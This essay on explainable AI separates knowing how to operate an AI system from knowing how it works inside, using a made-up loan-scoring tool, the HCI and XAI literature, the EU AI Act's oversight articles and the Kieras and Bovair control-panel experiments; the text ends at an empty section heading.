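# Knowing how to operate an AI system and knowing how it works: the difference and how to measure it

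## Two kinds of understanding of one system

Operational understanding of an AI system is knowing how to use it to reach a goal, including what to do when it fails. Structural understanding is knowing the system's parts, how they interact and why they produce its outputs. A person can have either without much of the other. Most drivers can use an automatic gearbox without being able to say what happens inside it, and an engineer who designs gearboxes may drive badly. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, have separated the two since the 1980s. Explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who use, check or are affected by them, adopted the distinction from HCI. The distinction matters most for measuring understanding. An office that wants to know whether its staff understand a new AI tool can watch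 them use it or ask them how it works, and different people may well pass each test.

### Mental models

Researchers usually describe both kinds of understanding as mental models. A mental model is a person's internal representation of a system, which they use to explain it, predict it and choose actions. The idea comes from psychology, where Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality to anticipate events. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) often use the term more loosely. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2018) basically defines a mental model as a user's understanding of the AI system, and distinguishes it from a "user model", which is a program's representation of the person.

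A mental model can be false and still guide what someone does. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent, an AI program that writes and edits software on the user's behalf, cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. That list tells version-control software which files to leave out of a project's history. The belief is wrong, and acting on it can send sensitive data to an outside company. The programmer may still get good code from the agent every day.

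*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), a study of people adjusting a music recommender, contains the definitions that later studies of AI systems still cite. Someone with a functional, or shallow, model knows how to use a computer but not how it works in detail. A structural, or deep, model is a detailed understanding of how and why it works. The paper's example is that someone who knows how to use a computer can't necessarily fix one that fails to power on.

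"Functional" has since changed meaning. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026), a review of 88 empirical studies, describes the classic pair as knowing how the system behaves and knowing how it works internally. Knowing how a system behaves is close to knowing how to use it, but a person can describe a chatbot's behavior accurately without knowing how to get a usable answer from it. "Operational understanding" avoids this ambiguity because it refers only to use. The review also found studies that fall outside the pair, including some that look for analogies people draw between an AI system and something familiar, or for human traits they attribute to it.

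### Where the distinction came from

The words "structure" and "function" came into HCI from the theory of design. diSessa (1985), in *A Principled Design for an Integrated Computational Environment*, used them to plan Boxer, a programming system for people without technical training. An object's structure is the set of characteristics that define it and stay the same however it is used, while its function is the set that depends on a particular use, consequence or intention.

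diSessa's example of a functional model, taken from earlier work by Richard Young, is a pocket calculator. The user thinks of the keys as a way of writing out a sum on paper: type the problem, press the equals key, get the answer. For 3 + 5 that is all anyone needs. It offers no help with the key sequence 1 + +, which has no meaning as written arithmetic, although on some calculators it sets up a constant calculation. To work out what the machine will do next, the user needs some idea of its internal state after each key.

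In *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, Carroll and Olson (1987) reviewed what software users know and divided it into three types: simple sequences, methods and mental models.

A simple sequence is a series of actions that the user has learned by rote for one kind of task. For example, to print a file on the Michigan Terminal System, many users memorised two nearly nonsensical lines of commands and changed only the file name. The notes people stick to the edge of a screen usually record this kind of knowledge.

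Methods are more general than sequences. The user breaks a goal into smaller goals and chooses among several procedures for each. Someone typing corrections into a manuscript can reach the next correction by searching for a word, paging forward or moving the cursor, and will choose based on how far away it seems. Neither sequences nor methods contain any theory of how the software works.

Carroll and Olson keep the term "mental model" for knowledge that does contain such a theory. They define it as "a rich and elaborate structure" reflecting what the system contains, how it works and why it works that way. Its distinguishing feature is that the user can run it, trying out an action in the mind and observing the result before touching the keyboard. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (2026) still quotes this definition. Kulesza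 and colleagues use the term more broadly, so that a person who knows only how to use the computer also has a mental model, though a shallow one.

Roughly, sequences and methods make up operational understanding, and the model that can be run is structural understanding. This match is poor when it comes to failure. Analyses of sequences and methods can predict routine work down to the time for each keystroke, but Carroll and Olson note that the best-developed of them considers only error-free performance. Even skilled users spend at least a quarter of their time making errors and recovering from them. A person can memorise the manual's instructions for a failure that someone foresaw, but an unforeseen failure requires reasoning about what the system is doing, and a list of procedures is little help with that.

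Long practice with a system also does not reliably teach people how it works. Carroll and Olson describe a study in which Mayer and Bayman asked students who had experience with calculators to predict the results of key presses. Some expected the calculator to evaluate an expression as soon as they pressed a number key, some when they pressed plus, and some only when they pressed equals.

### A loan tool

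A made-up example, small enough to know completely, makes the two kinds of understanding easier to compare. A lender's clerks use a tool that scores loan applications. The clerk answers two yes-or-no questions: whether the applicant has a record of no missed payments, and whether the applicant has a high income. Every application starts at 30 points. The tool adds 20 for no missed payments, 10 for high income, and a further 15 if both hold. It approves at 60 or more. Write *P* = 1 for an applicant with no missed payments and *H* = 1 for one with a high income, and 0 otherwise. The rule is then:

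score = 30 + 20*P* + 10*H* + 15*PH*

| No missed payments | High income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30 | Not approved |
| Yes | No | 50 | Not approved |
| No | Yes | 40 | Not approved |
| Yes | Yes | 75 | Approved |

A clerk who can operate the tool knows what to enter, including in awkward cases, such as whether a payment two days late counts as missed and whether overtime counts towards income. The clerk knows that a higher score means a stronger application, and that a score of 75 does not mean a 75 percent chance that the applicant will repay. The clerk also knows when to refer a case to a senior colleague, for instance when the applicant disputes the payment record.

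Someone who knows the tool's structure knows the starting score of 30, the weights of 20 and 10, the threshold of 60, and the interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on another. High income adds 10 points for an applicant who has missed a payment and 25 for one who has not. This person can run the model in Carroll and Olson's sense. For example, they can work out that the tool would approve nobody if the lender raised the threshold to 80. They can also work out that if the lender dropped the 15-point bonus, the strongest applicants would score 60 and still pass.

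Structural knowledge comes in degrees, which can be measured by soundness and completeness. Soundness is how much of what a person believes about the system is true. Completeness is how much of what is true about the system the person knows. Someone who knows the two weights, and believes nothing else about the tool, has a sound but incomplete model. Someone who knows the whole rule but also thinks the tool penalises young applicants has a complete model that is not fully sound. To score either measure, an examiner needs an answer key that describes the system. The loan tool serves as the example here mainly because its key fits on one line.

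A person could also memorize the four rows of the table and predict every score without thinking about weights, which is easy to mistake for structural understanding. Carroll and Olson, following Young, call this a surrogate, which reproduces the system's outputs perfectly but does not show how the system arrives at them. They contrast it with a "glass box", which mimics the system just as well and also gives its inner components a meaning the user can grasp. They doubted that people have complete surrogates in mind even for simple devices, because Young had found one hard to construct for a pocket calculator. A surrogate with only four rows is quick to learn, but a person who knows only those rows cannot work out the new scores when the lender changes a weight.

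An incorrect model of the tool can still give correct decisions. Someone who overlooks the interaction and thinks the points simply add up would expect the strongest applicant to score 60, when the tool gives 75, but would still get all four decisions right.

### Explanations of the tool

Much of XAI consists of methods for producing explanations. Surveys such as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) commonly sort these methods by scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, for example by saying that this applicant scored 50 and fell short because of a low income. A global explanation describes the system's behaviour as a whole. The loan tool's one-line rule is a complete global explanation.

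Feature attribution, a common type of local explanation, gives each input feature a share of the credit for one output. One well-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. It takes the features in every possible order and averages what each one adds. The strongest applicant, for example, scores 45 points more than an applicant with neither advantage. Having no missed payments adds 20 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes after high income, so its share is the average, 27.5. High income adds 10 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its share is 17.5.

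The two shares sum to 45, but neither number appears in the tool's rule. Another reasonable procedure is to take away one of the applicant's advantages at a time and see how far the score falls. This gives 35 for the payment record and 25 for income, which add up to 60, more than the 45 points to be divided. Both calculations are correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of such methods that attributions are meaningful only relative to their mathematical assumptions, and that researchers should report those assumptions. A clerk who reads "payment record: 27.5" on the screen has learned something true about one applicant, but if the clerk takes that number for the weight in the tool's rule, the explanation has produced a false belief about the tool's structure.

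### Neither list contains the other

The clerk's knowledge does not include the structure. A clerk can enter every case correctly, explain the result to the applicant and refer the right files upstairs without having heard of the 15-point bonus.

Less obviously, someone can know the rule without knowing how to operate the tool. The rule doesn't cover late payments, overtime or disputed records. The lender's procedures do, and they can't be worked out from the weights. A programmer who wrote the tool could therefore mishandle the first difficult file. What the clerk and the programmer know may overlap. If the clerks' manual prints the pass mark, for example, the clerk knows the threshold too.

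diSessa made the same argument about programming. A learner may know exactly how a variable stores and returns a value and still not see that programmers use variables to pass information from one procedure to another. In Pascal, programmers often issue the command to print a line when they have nothing to print, because they want its side effect of moving to the next line. Beginners usually have to learn this trick from someone, since the meaning of the command does not suggest it. For diSessa such knowledge of typical uses is part of understanding a system, and a model built to explain the mechanism leaves it out.

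Other researchers treat the two kinds of understanding as nested. Kulesza and colleagues write that structural models are more complete than functional ones. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, a study of AI writing assistants, say that a structural model adds knowledge of how the system works to knowledge of how to use it. Both teams' experiments fit this view, since every participant learned how to operate the system and one group also learned how it works. This design is sensible because it isolates the effect of the extra lesson, but it also builds the nesting into the experiments, because no participant learned only how the system works.

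The nested reading works as a description of a course of instruction, but the loan tool is a counterexample to it as a general claim about knowledge. Requiring complete knowledge does not solve the problem, because completeness depends on what the examiner puts in the answer key. The programmer's knowledge is complete if the key contains only the scoring rule. If the key also covers late payments and disputed records, the programmer has gaps that an experienced clerk does not. A high score on questions about the mechanism is therefore evidence of operational skill only when there is separate reason to think the person has also learned to use the system.

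## Deciding which understanding a person needs

Someone can know how the loan tool works without being able to operate it, or operate it without knowing how it works. A test designer therefore has to decide first what the people taking the test need to understand. This decision should be based on what they have to do, because job titles are rarely specific enough. Some clerks only enter applications, while others must also give rejected applicants a reason, which takes more knowledge of the tool. The designer should then write down the required understanding precisely enough for two examiners to agree on whether someone has it.

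### Knowing that and knowing how

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding into comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, and enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something. Each can be shallow or deep, which gives four combinations. Depth is a matter of degree, and what counts as deep depends on the subject and the goal.

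Their example is a short program that prints the song "99 bottles" using a while-loop, which repeats a block of instructions as long as some condition holds. The program sets a counter to 99, and as long as the counter is above zero it prints a verse and subtracts one.

Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and that the block runs only while the counter is above zero. Someone with deep comprehension also sees that the block changes the counter, which eventually ends the loop. They may notice that the program will print "1 bottles", and can think of other uses for a while-loop, such as retrying a download until the whole file has arrived. Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77 or count down in twos. Fixing the "1 bottles" line takes deep enabledness, because the programmer has to rearrange the code and combine several loops.

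The mixed fields, where a person is stronger in one kind of understanding than the other, are the most interesting for a test designer. A self-taught programmer may get loop conditions right from experience but have trouble saying why they are right. A person in the opposite field has learned all about spinning wheels, fibres and twist but has no practical sense of how fast to draw out the wool or how to stop the wheel. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, and Buschmeier and colleagues describe it as rare but a persistent problem in education.

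These two pairs of terms do not exactly match operational and structural understanding. The loan clerk's knowledge that a score is not a probability of repayment is comprehension, because the clerk can state it, but it is also part of knowing how to use the tool. Rewriting a loop is enabledness, but it requires knowing how the program works inside. An examiner can therefore test either operational or structural understanding by asking for statements or actions.

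Buschmeier and colleagues also claim that comprehension and enabledness depend on each other, and that very shallow comprehension never accompanies fairly deep enabledness in real life. They argue that deep enabledness includes choosing the right help in a new situation, and that asking a chatbot a precise question takes some conceptual knowledge of the problem. They add that comprehension only becomes visible through what people can do, and cite research on language production suggesting that the two share representations in the brain. The relationship can also change, as when a skill becomes automatic and a person may lose the ability to explain it.

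The argument about choosing help follows partly from their definition of deep enabledness, which already includes flexible use in unfamiliar contexts. One of their examples fits the claim poorly, because native English speakers use "I am eating" and "I eat" correctly even though many could not explain the choice. The claim is more convincing if comprehension means knowledge of the task. A clerk who handles unusual applications well must know a lot about income and payment records, but this does not show that the clerk knows, or needs to know, the tool's weights.

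The point about visibility is useful even if one disagrees with the rest. A written question about the tool's rule also tests reading and writing, so a clerk who answers badly may understand the rule better than the answer suggests.

### Six abilities

The phrase "understands the system" doesn't specify anything an examiner can observe. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose replacing it with abilities, which an experiment can measure. They collect six groups of abilities from philosophy, psychology, education and AI research, and illustrate them with a hiring case. An AI system ranks job applicants, including one called April, using material such as résumés and ability tests, and a hiring manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview.

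Speith and colleagues do not sort the abilities into operational and structural ones, but a simple way to do so is to ask whether someone who knew nothing about the system's internals could still exercise each ability reliably.

Recognizing means understanding what a piece of information stands for. The manager recognizes that the system has ranked April in tenth place. This is operational understanding, because it requires a readable screen but no knowledge of how the system works. It can still be hard, because many explanation formats, such as correlation matrices, mean little to people without training.

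Assessing means judging whether an output or another aspect of the system is inadequate. It is disputable whether this takes structural understanding, because the answer depends on the fault. Anyone can see that an image classifier has failed when it labels a person as a gorilla. It is much harder to see whether April's rank is unfair, and the person assessing it may need to know what the system based the rank on.

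Predicting means anticipating what the system will do. A job consultant who has seen the system rank many applicants may correctly expect it to rank April highly. Speith and colleagues accept that people can learn to predict from inputs and outputs alone, but think accurate prediction often takes some insight into what happens between them. This makes predicting the most disputed of the six. A correct prediction shows that a person knows how the system behaves, but not how they know it.

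Intervening means acting on a system to reach a goal. April can add information to her application that she knows the system favours. This kind of intervention is operational, though she needs to know which information matters. A developer can make a structural intervention by changing how the system processes applications, for instance to make it fairer.

An explanation can be partial or complete. If the hiring system is a decision tree, a chain of branching questions, a partial explanation of a ranking might name an influential feature such as education. A complete explanation would describe all the branching points, how they are arranged and how they produce the output. Giving a complete explanation clearly takes structural understanding, but it is disputable whether giving a partial one does, because a manager can read the influential feature off a screen and repeat it.

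Designing means specifying the parts of a system and how they work together to meet its requirements. It is structural, and the most demanding of the six. Training a neural network does not count as designing, because the person who trains it does not specify how it works.

The abilities can be roughly ordered by difficulty. Recognizing is the easiest, designing is the hardest, and intervening and explaining are at the same level. A person can have a harder ability without having an easier one. For example, someone may be able to explain how a system reached an output but know too little about hiring to assess whether the output was appropriate. Not everyone needs the hardest ability. Speith and colleagues want explanations to support whichever ability the purpose requires.

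Their fairness example shows how a person's purpose determines which ability that person needs. April wants to know whether the system rejected her unfairly, so she needs to assess how protected attributes, such as gender, influenced one decision. Sam, an external auditor, wants to know whether the system as a whole meets a statistical standard of fairness, so he needs to assess its overall behaviour and predict whether it will keep meeting the standard. If the system fails the standard, a developer needs to intervene so that the system meets it.

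One objection to defining understanding by abilities is that a person may understand a system but lack the words to explain it. That is true, but the person still needs those words if the job includes explaining. Another objection is that people can display an ability without understanding anything, by parroting an explanation or making a lucky guess. Speith and colleagues answer that parroting doesn't count as explaining, or guessing as predicting, and that a careful examiner can tell the difference by asking the person to rephrase the explanation or make predictions across a range of cases. The range matters because, with the loan tool, a person who answers "not approved" every time is right about three of the four possible applicants.

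### Whether reliable use is enough

Some philosophers think that knowing how to use a system and what it tends to do misses the point of explainable AI (XAI). Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues this by contrasting functional with mechanistic understanding, a distinction from psychology. An alarm clock's beep can be explained mechanistically, by a circuit closing, or functionally, by its owner having set it for seven. Functional understanding of an AI model covers its purpose and the relation between its input features and its decisions. Many popular explanation methods aim only for functional understanding. They vary the input and record how the output changes, without examining the model's internals.

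Páez argues that this falls short. A model's good record shows that it found patterns in past data, but these may not hold in future data, a problem known as dataset shift. Functional explanations are also easy to tailor to what users like to hear, which invites oversimplification. And when a model produces an unexpected and harmful result, its past accuracy does not help anyone decide who is to blame, because that requires knowing why the model produced the result.

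These points rest on Páez's view that understanding why something happens requires being able to answer what-if questions about it. A person may know from the news that greenhouse gases warm the earth but be unable to say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures. For Páez, this person knows why the earth is warming but does not understand why. Likewise, trying out different inputs on an AI model supports only weak generalisations, because real what-if reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works. Understanding a single decision therefore requires at least some understanding of the model that made it.

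Páez accepts an account of a system's inner workings that is not perfectly true. A subway map distorts distances and tunnel routes, but it is useful to travellers as long as the lines, stations and intersections are right. A simplified model of a complex AI system can be useful in the same way if its users know where it stops being accurate. An examiner who follows Páez could mark answers against a simplified description, provided it preserves the relationships that matter for the person's purpose.

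The opposing view is that most purposes only require a system that works and people who use it properly. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that the "black box problem" is as important as people assume, and argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. They are therefore of little use in solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. As Speith and colleagues describe the argument, researchers should work directly on their actual aims. If they want fairness, for example, they should make the system fair rather than try to define understanding.

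In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a related but milder position on AI in medicine. Grote argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it may hinder making sure that a model works beyond the data used to build it, or helping clinicians and machines decide well together. Grote also examines rivals to explainable AI, including reliabilism, roughly the view that a good enough record of reliability justifies relying on a model.

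The loan tool helps test both positions. Suppose the lender opens a branch that attracts recent graduates in their first well-paid jobs. Many have never borrowed, so they have no missed payments, and the tool gives them 75 points and approves them. Someone who knows the rule can see in advance that it treats an empty record like a good one. If this is a mistake, a lender that only tracks repayments won't find out until some loans have gone bad. Páez is right that structural knowledge helps here, but it may be enough for one person at the lender to have it, while the clerks go on as before.

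An investigator assigning blame for a refusal also has to look at the application and the rule together. Suppose a clerk wrongly enters a missed payment for an applicant with a high income, so the score drops from 75 to 40 and the application is refused. The investigator can't tell from the tool's accuracy record whether the entry, the rule or the threshold caused the refusal.

Speith and colleagues also reply to Krishnan that making a system fair does not satisfy someone who needs to know that it is fair. For example, a lender may treat an applicant fairly while the applicant has no way of telling. Speith and colleagues add that the same few abilities serve many aims, so those abilities are worth describing once.

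Páez concedes in a footnote that users and owners of book and film recommenders don't need to know how the mechanism works, because learning it takes more effort than it is worth. The same is true of much everyday AI use. Being able to use a system reliably is enough when mistakes do little harm and nobody has to justify the result. The case for structural understanding is strongest for people who have to foresee failures that testing did not cover, or answer for them afterwards.

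### What "functional" means

Páez uses "functional understanding" to mean understanding how a system behaves, whereas Kulesza and colleagues use "functional model" to mean an understanding of how to use it. So even if Páez's argument succeeds, it does not show that operational understanding is worthless.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, use "functional understanding" in nearly the opposite sense. They mean knowledge of a trained AI system's overall functional organisation, which is structural understanding: knowing which internal components do what and how they work together. They recommend seeking it through mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inside of a trained system much as biologists study an organism.

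One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that sticking a handwritten label reading "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. An explanation that highlights the label shows what the model responded to, but not why the label outweighed the fruit. Inside the model, the researchers found components that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

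A training requirement for "functional understanding" could mean that staff must be able to use the system, know how its outputs vary with its inputs, or know how it is organised internally. Whoever writes the requirement should specify which.

### Writing the requirement

In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) propose that engineers specify human understanding as a requirement from the start, as they do speed or security. They distinguish four reasons for wanting it. The first is effective action, which covers using results, finding faults and knowing when to rely on the system. The second is reflective agency, which means deciding which goals to pursue. The third is collective governance, which covers who decides, who bears the risks and who answers for the outcome. The fourth is epistemic value, which means understanding for its own sake, as when someone studies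 an AI-generated proof out of curiosity. More than one reason can apply to the same requirement.

An understanding requirement then specifies who needs to understand what, why, and in what scope and depth. It also specifies what support the person may use, what resources are available, when to revise the requirement and who may do so. Where assessment is appropriate, it includes the evidence that would show that the person has the required understanding, the task, the tools allowed, the criteria, the assessor and the event that triggers a new assessment. In one example, an operator uses approved records to interpret an unfamiliar operating condition, identify the relevant limit and justify escalation. The assessor agrees the criteria before the exercise.

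For a loan clerk, the main entries might look like this:

| Entry | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reason | Effective action: correct processing of applications |
| Recipient | Clerks who enter applications without supervision |
| Object | The two questions, the score and the referral procedure |
| Scope and depth | All routine cases, late payments, overtime and disputed records; no knowledge of the weights |
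| Permitted support | The clerks' manual, but no help from colleagues |
| Evidence | Correct entry or referral of a set of unfamiliar files |
| Assessor | A senior clerk who has agreed the answers in advance |
| New assessment | After any change to the questions or the procedure |

The entry on permitted support is easy to overlook, but it greatly affects who passes, for example when a clerk has to remember the overtime rule rather than just find it in the manual. The entry on scope keeps people from reading too much into a pass. Zhu and colleagues warn that a record of someone's understanding should state its limits and cannot serve as a universal credential.

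Zhu and colleagues applied their proposal to two hypothetical cases but did not measure whether it helped anyone understand a system better. The list of entries is still a good checklist, mainly because designers who fill it in have to write down choices that would otherwise stay implicit.

Which qualities matter in an explanation also depends on its purpose. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 explainable AI experts and 32 potential users of an AI investment tool to rate twelve qualities for different contexts of use, on a five-point scale. Completeness, meaning that the explanation covers everything the system uses or applies to many of its outputs, ranked third for auditing a model, with an average of 4.28, but tenth for supporting a single decision, with 3.34. Communicating how certain the system is ranked first for supporting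 a decision, with 4.31. Faithfulness, meaning that the explanation is true to how the system works, was clearly first for auditing, with 4.66, but fourth for a first look at what a system can do, behind ease of understanding and openness about uncertainty and limits.

The experts rated these qualities for five applications, including loan evaluation. Their ratings differed significantly by context of use, but not by application. This supports starting from the purpose, but the samples were small and the ratings are opinions. Liao and colleagues did not test whether explanations with the preferred qualities helped people do anything better.

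### What European law requires of overseers

For some systems, the law already states part of the requirement. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI according to risk, and its Article 14 concerns human oversight of high-risk systems. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows no change to Article 14. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

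- properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Most of this is operational. Interpreting an output is close to what Speith and colleagues call recognizing, and overriding or stopping a system is part of knowing what to do when it fails. The list does not mention components, weights or training. Article 13, on the information that must accompany a system, also mostly concerns operation. Systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover matters such as intended purpose, accuracy and known risks, but they must include information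 for explaining outputs only "where applicable".

Kästner and Crook interpret Article 14 as requiring more. They think detailed knowledge of a system's internal organisation is crucial for understanding its capacities and limitations, and for intervening. They argue that testing cannot cover every input, so some failures, like CLIP's, will surprise anyone who has not examined how the system works internally.

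That is a good argument for having somebody investigate how the system works inside, but it doesn't show that every overseer must. An overseer can notice that the loan tool has suddenly begun approving everyone, and stop it, without knowing the rule it follows. Diagnosing the cause and discovering the system's limitations are separate jobs. The provider's engineers can do both and tell the overseer what to watch for. The wording "as appropriate and proportionate" allows this division of labour, but it also allows stricter demands where an overseer has to act alone and quickly.

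Article 14 also places a duty on providers, which covers how they design and supply systems. It specifies what overseers must be enabled to do, but sets no examination or pass mark. Article 4, the Act's more general provision on AI literacy, is now less strict. The recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), state that organisations previously had to ensure their staff's AI literacy and now have to take measures to support its development.

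The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 14 will therefore not apply to a lender's system of this kind until then, and the lender will have to write its own, more specific requirement in any case.

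### Four people and one loan tool

Even for a system as simple as the loan tool, people can need very different kinds of understanding. Beyond the requirement described above, clerks need to know which answers counted against an applicant if the lender expects them to explain refusals.

An applicant needs to know what would change the result. Approval requires both a clean payment record and a high income. Someone with a clean record and a modest income would therefore be approved if their income were high, while someone with missed payments and a modest income would need to improve both. Applicants need to know this rule, but not the weights. They also need to see what the clerk entered, in case it is wrong.

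Suppose the auditor has to check whether the lender approves two groups at similar rates and will continue to do so. Past approval rates show whether the rates have been similar. To judge whether they will stay similar, the auditor needs to know the lender's rule. Under that rule, a group's approval rate equals the share of its applicants who have both no missed payments and a high income. If 60 percent of a group have no missed payments and 50 percent have a high income, the share with both could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, so the auditor needs more than those two figures. The auditor also has to know how clerks record late payments, because a rule that treats both groups the same still gives uneven results if clerks are stricter with one group.

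The developer has to change the tool without causing unwanted effects. If the lender wants to approve everyone with a clean record, the developer can lower the threshold from 60 to 50. Applicants with a high income and missed payments would still fail, with 40 points. The developer should be able to see, before making the change, that a threshold of 40 would approve them too.

| Person | Purpose | Must be able to | Knowledge of the inside | Main kind of understanding |
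|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Process applications correctly | Enter awkward cases, read the score, refer disputed files | None, unless the clerk must give reasons | Operational |
| Applicant | Obtain a loan or contest a refusal | Check the entries, identify what would bring approval | That approval takes both advantages | Operational, with one piece of structure |
| Auditor | Judge whether approval rates are and will remain similar across groups | Compare past rates, predict rates for new applicants, check how clerks enter data | The rule and the threshold | Both |
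| Developer | Change the tool safely | Alter the rule and foresee the effect on every type of applicant | The whole rule, including the interaction | Structural |

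## Whether teaching how a system works helps people operate it

The sample requirement for loan clerks doesn't include knowing the tool's weights, because clerks can process applications without that knowledge. It should include that knowledge if it would help clerks do the job better. Researchers usually test whether this kind of knowledge helps by teaching two groups to operate a system, also teaching one group how it works inside, and then comparing how well the groups operate it.

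*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) begins with two strong intuitions about whether knowing how a device works helps people use it. One is that it must help. The other is that it makes little difference, since almost everyone can dial an overseas call and very few people know how the telephone system works. The experiments used a device simple enough to explain in a few pages.

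### The control panel

The device was a panel with a power switch, a three-way selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. A computer simulated the workings behind the panel.

One group, the model group, first studied a "device model", Kieras and Bovair's term for knowledge of a device's internal mechanism. This group read that the panel controlled the phasers, or beam weapons, of the starship in the television series *Star Trek*. Power flows from the ship to an energy booster and then to two accumulators, which store it. The selector connects either the main or the secondary accumulator to the phaser bank, and each accumulator has its own firing button. Of the four lights, one shows that the ship's power is on, two show that the booster and the main accumulator are working and receiving power, and one flashes when the phasers fire.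 The secondary accumulator has no light. The model group had a diagram of these connections and had to answer every quiz question correctly before going on. The other group, the rote group, learned nothing about phasers or power and knew the controls only by their abbreviated labels.

Each group had 20 people, and both learned the same ten procedures from the same instructions. Two were for normal operation, one with each accumulator. The other eight dealt with malfunctions, either by switching to the other accumulator or by reporting that the device could not work. Kieras and Bovair deliberately made four of the procedures longer than necessary. For a failed booster, for example, participants learned to switch on the power, set the selector, press the firing button and only then report a fault. But someone who sees that the booster's light is dark can report the fault right after switching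 on the power, because no power can get past the booster.

Participants practised each procedure until they had performed it correctly three times in a row. They took one test immediately, then a second in which the experimenters invited them to use shortcuts. A week later, 37 of the 40 returned for a third test.

| Measure | Rote group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn one procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
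| Correct performance, all three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct performance after a week | 71% | 78% |
| Shortcuts used when one was possible, all three tests | 8% | 40% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |

Kieras and Bovair put the typical gain at about 20 percent. The difference in shortcuts was much larger. After a week, the model group still used a shortcut in 48 percent of the cases that allowed one, compared with 16 percent for the rote group. When people were invited to improvise, the model group stayed at about 80 percent correct in the second test, while the rote group fell from 70 to 60 percent.

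The results varied a lot between procedures. The model group learned only three of the ten significantly faster than the rote group. Two of those three were the first in which an accumulator failed and the participant had to switch to the other. The rote group took more than twice as long to learn one of these two procedures and almost three times as long to learn the other. The extra steps probably seemed arbitrary to people who did not know that the device had two stores of power. The groups differed much less in normal operation. A week later, 99 percent of the model group and 95 percent of the rote group could still fire with the main accumulator when nothing was wrong.

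People who knew the mechanism did not always draw the right conclusion from it. When the phaser bank itself fails, the main accumulator's light is on, so that accumulator must be working and trying the other one is pointless. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. In the test after a week, only 21 percent of the rote group and 11 percent of the model group handled this fault correctly.

The model group also gave up more often without pressing the firing button. This mistake accounted for 28 percent of their 174 errors and 5 percent of the rote group's 300, or roughly 49 cases against 15. Kieras and Bovair use this to rule out the idea that the *Star Trek* story simply made people try harder, since extra effort should not increase any type of error. They also conclude that a device model can make some aspects of performance worse. One possible reason is that people who reason from the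 lights sometimes reason badly and stop too early, whereas people who know only the steps press the button because it comes next.

In the lesson, participants took an average of 1,141 seconds, or 19 minutes, to learn the device model and pass the quiz. They then saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so their total training took about six minutes longer. In the project's final report, *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, Kieras (1985) calls the time spent and the time saved roughly the same, which slightly understates the extra time. The better argument for the lesson is that people remembered more afterwards and coped better with some of the faults.

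### The inference hypothesis

Kieras and Bovair argue that knowing how a device works helps only if people can use that knowledge to infer how to operate it. Someone who forgets a step can then work it out again, and someone who has learned a clumsy procedure can see which steps to drop. On this view, the knowledge can be shallow and incomplete, as long as it is relevant to the user's goals. It helps most when people face an unfamiliar device, a new goal or a malfunction, or return to a device after a long gap. It may not help when the device is very simple or people have practised the procedure well.

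Their second study tested this more directly, because nobody taught the participants any procedures. Ten people, five in each group, had to work out for themselves how to make the light flash while thinking aloud. The model group had the diagram in front of them throughout.

Firing with the main accumulator takes at least seven actions, where an action is a switch change or a button press. All five people in the model group found this procedure first, in an average of 7.4 actions. Four of the five in the rote group first found the procedure for the secondary accumulator. It takes only five actions, but they needed an average of 26. In the first round of malfunctions, the rote group averaged 23.1 actions per fault and the model group averaged 9.2.

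The two groups also gave different reasons for what they did. The rote group described search strategies, such as working across the panel from left to right. Some decided that the device failed at random, and three of the five suspected the experimenters of tricking them. The model group talked about power and components. One wasted two actions by trying to fire before switching the power on, but did so for a sensible reason, to see whether the accumulators still held a charge.

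The rote group eventually caught up. By their third round they needed 8.2 actions per fault, about the same as the 8.4 that the model group had needed in its second, although the experimenters judged that three of the five had still not settled into a stable performance when their time ran out. A test given only after long practice can therefore miss a benefit that was large at the start.

### Which facts about the inside help

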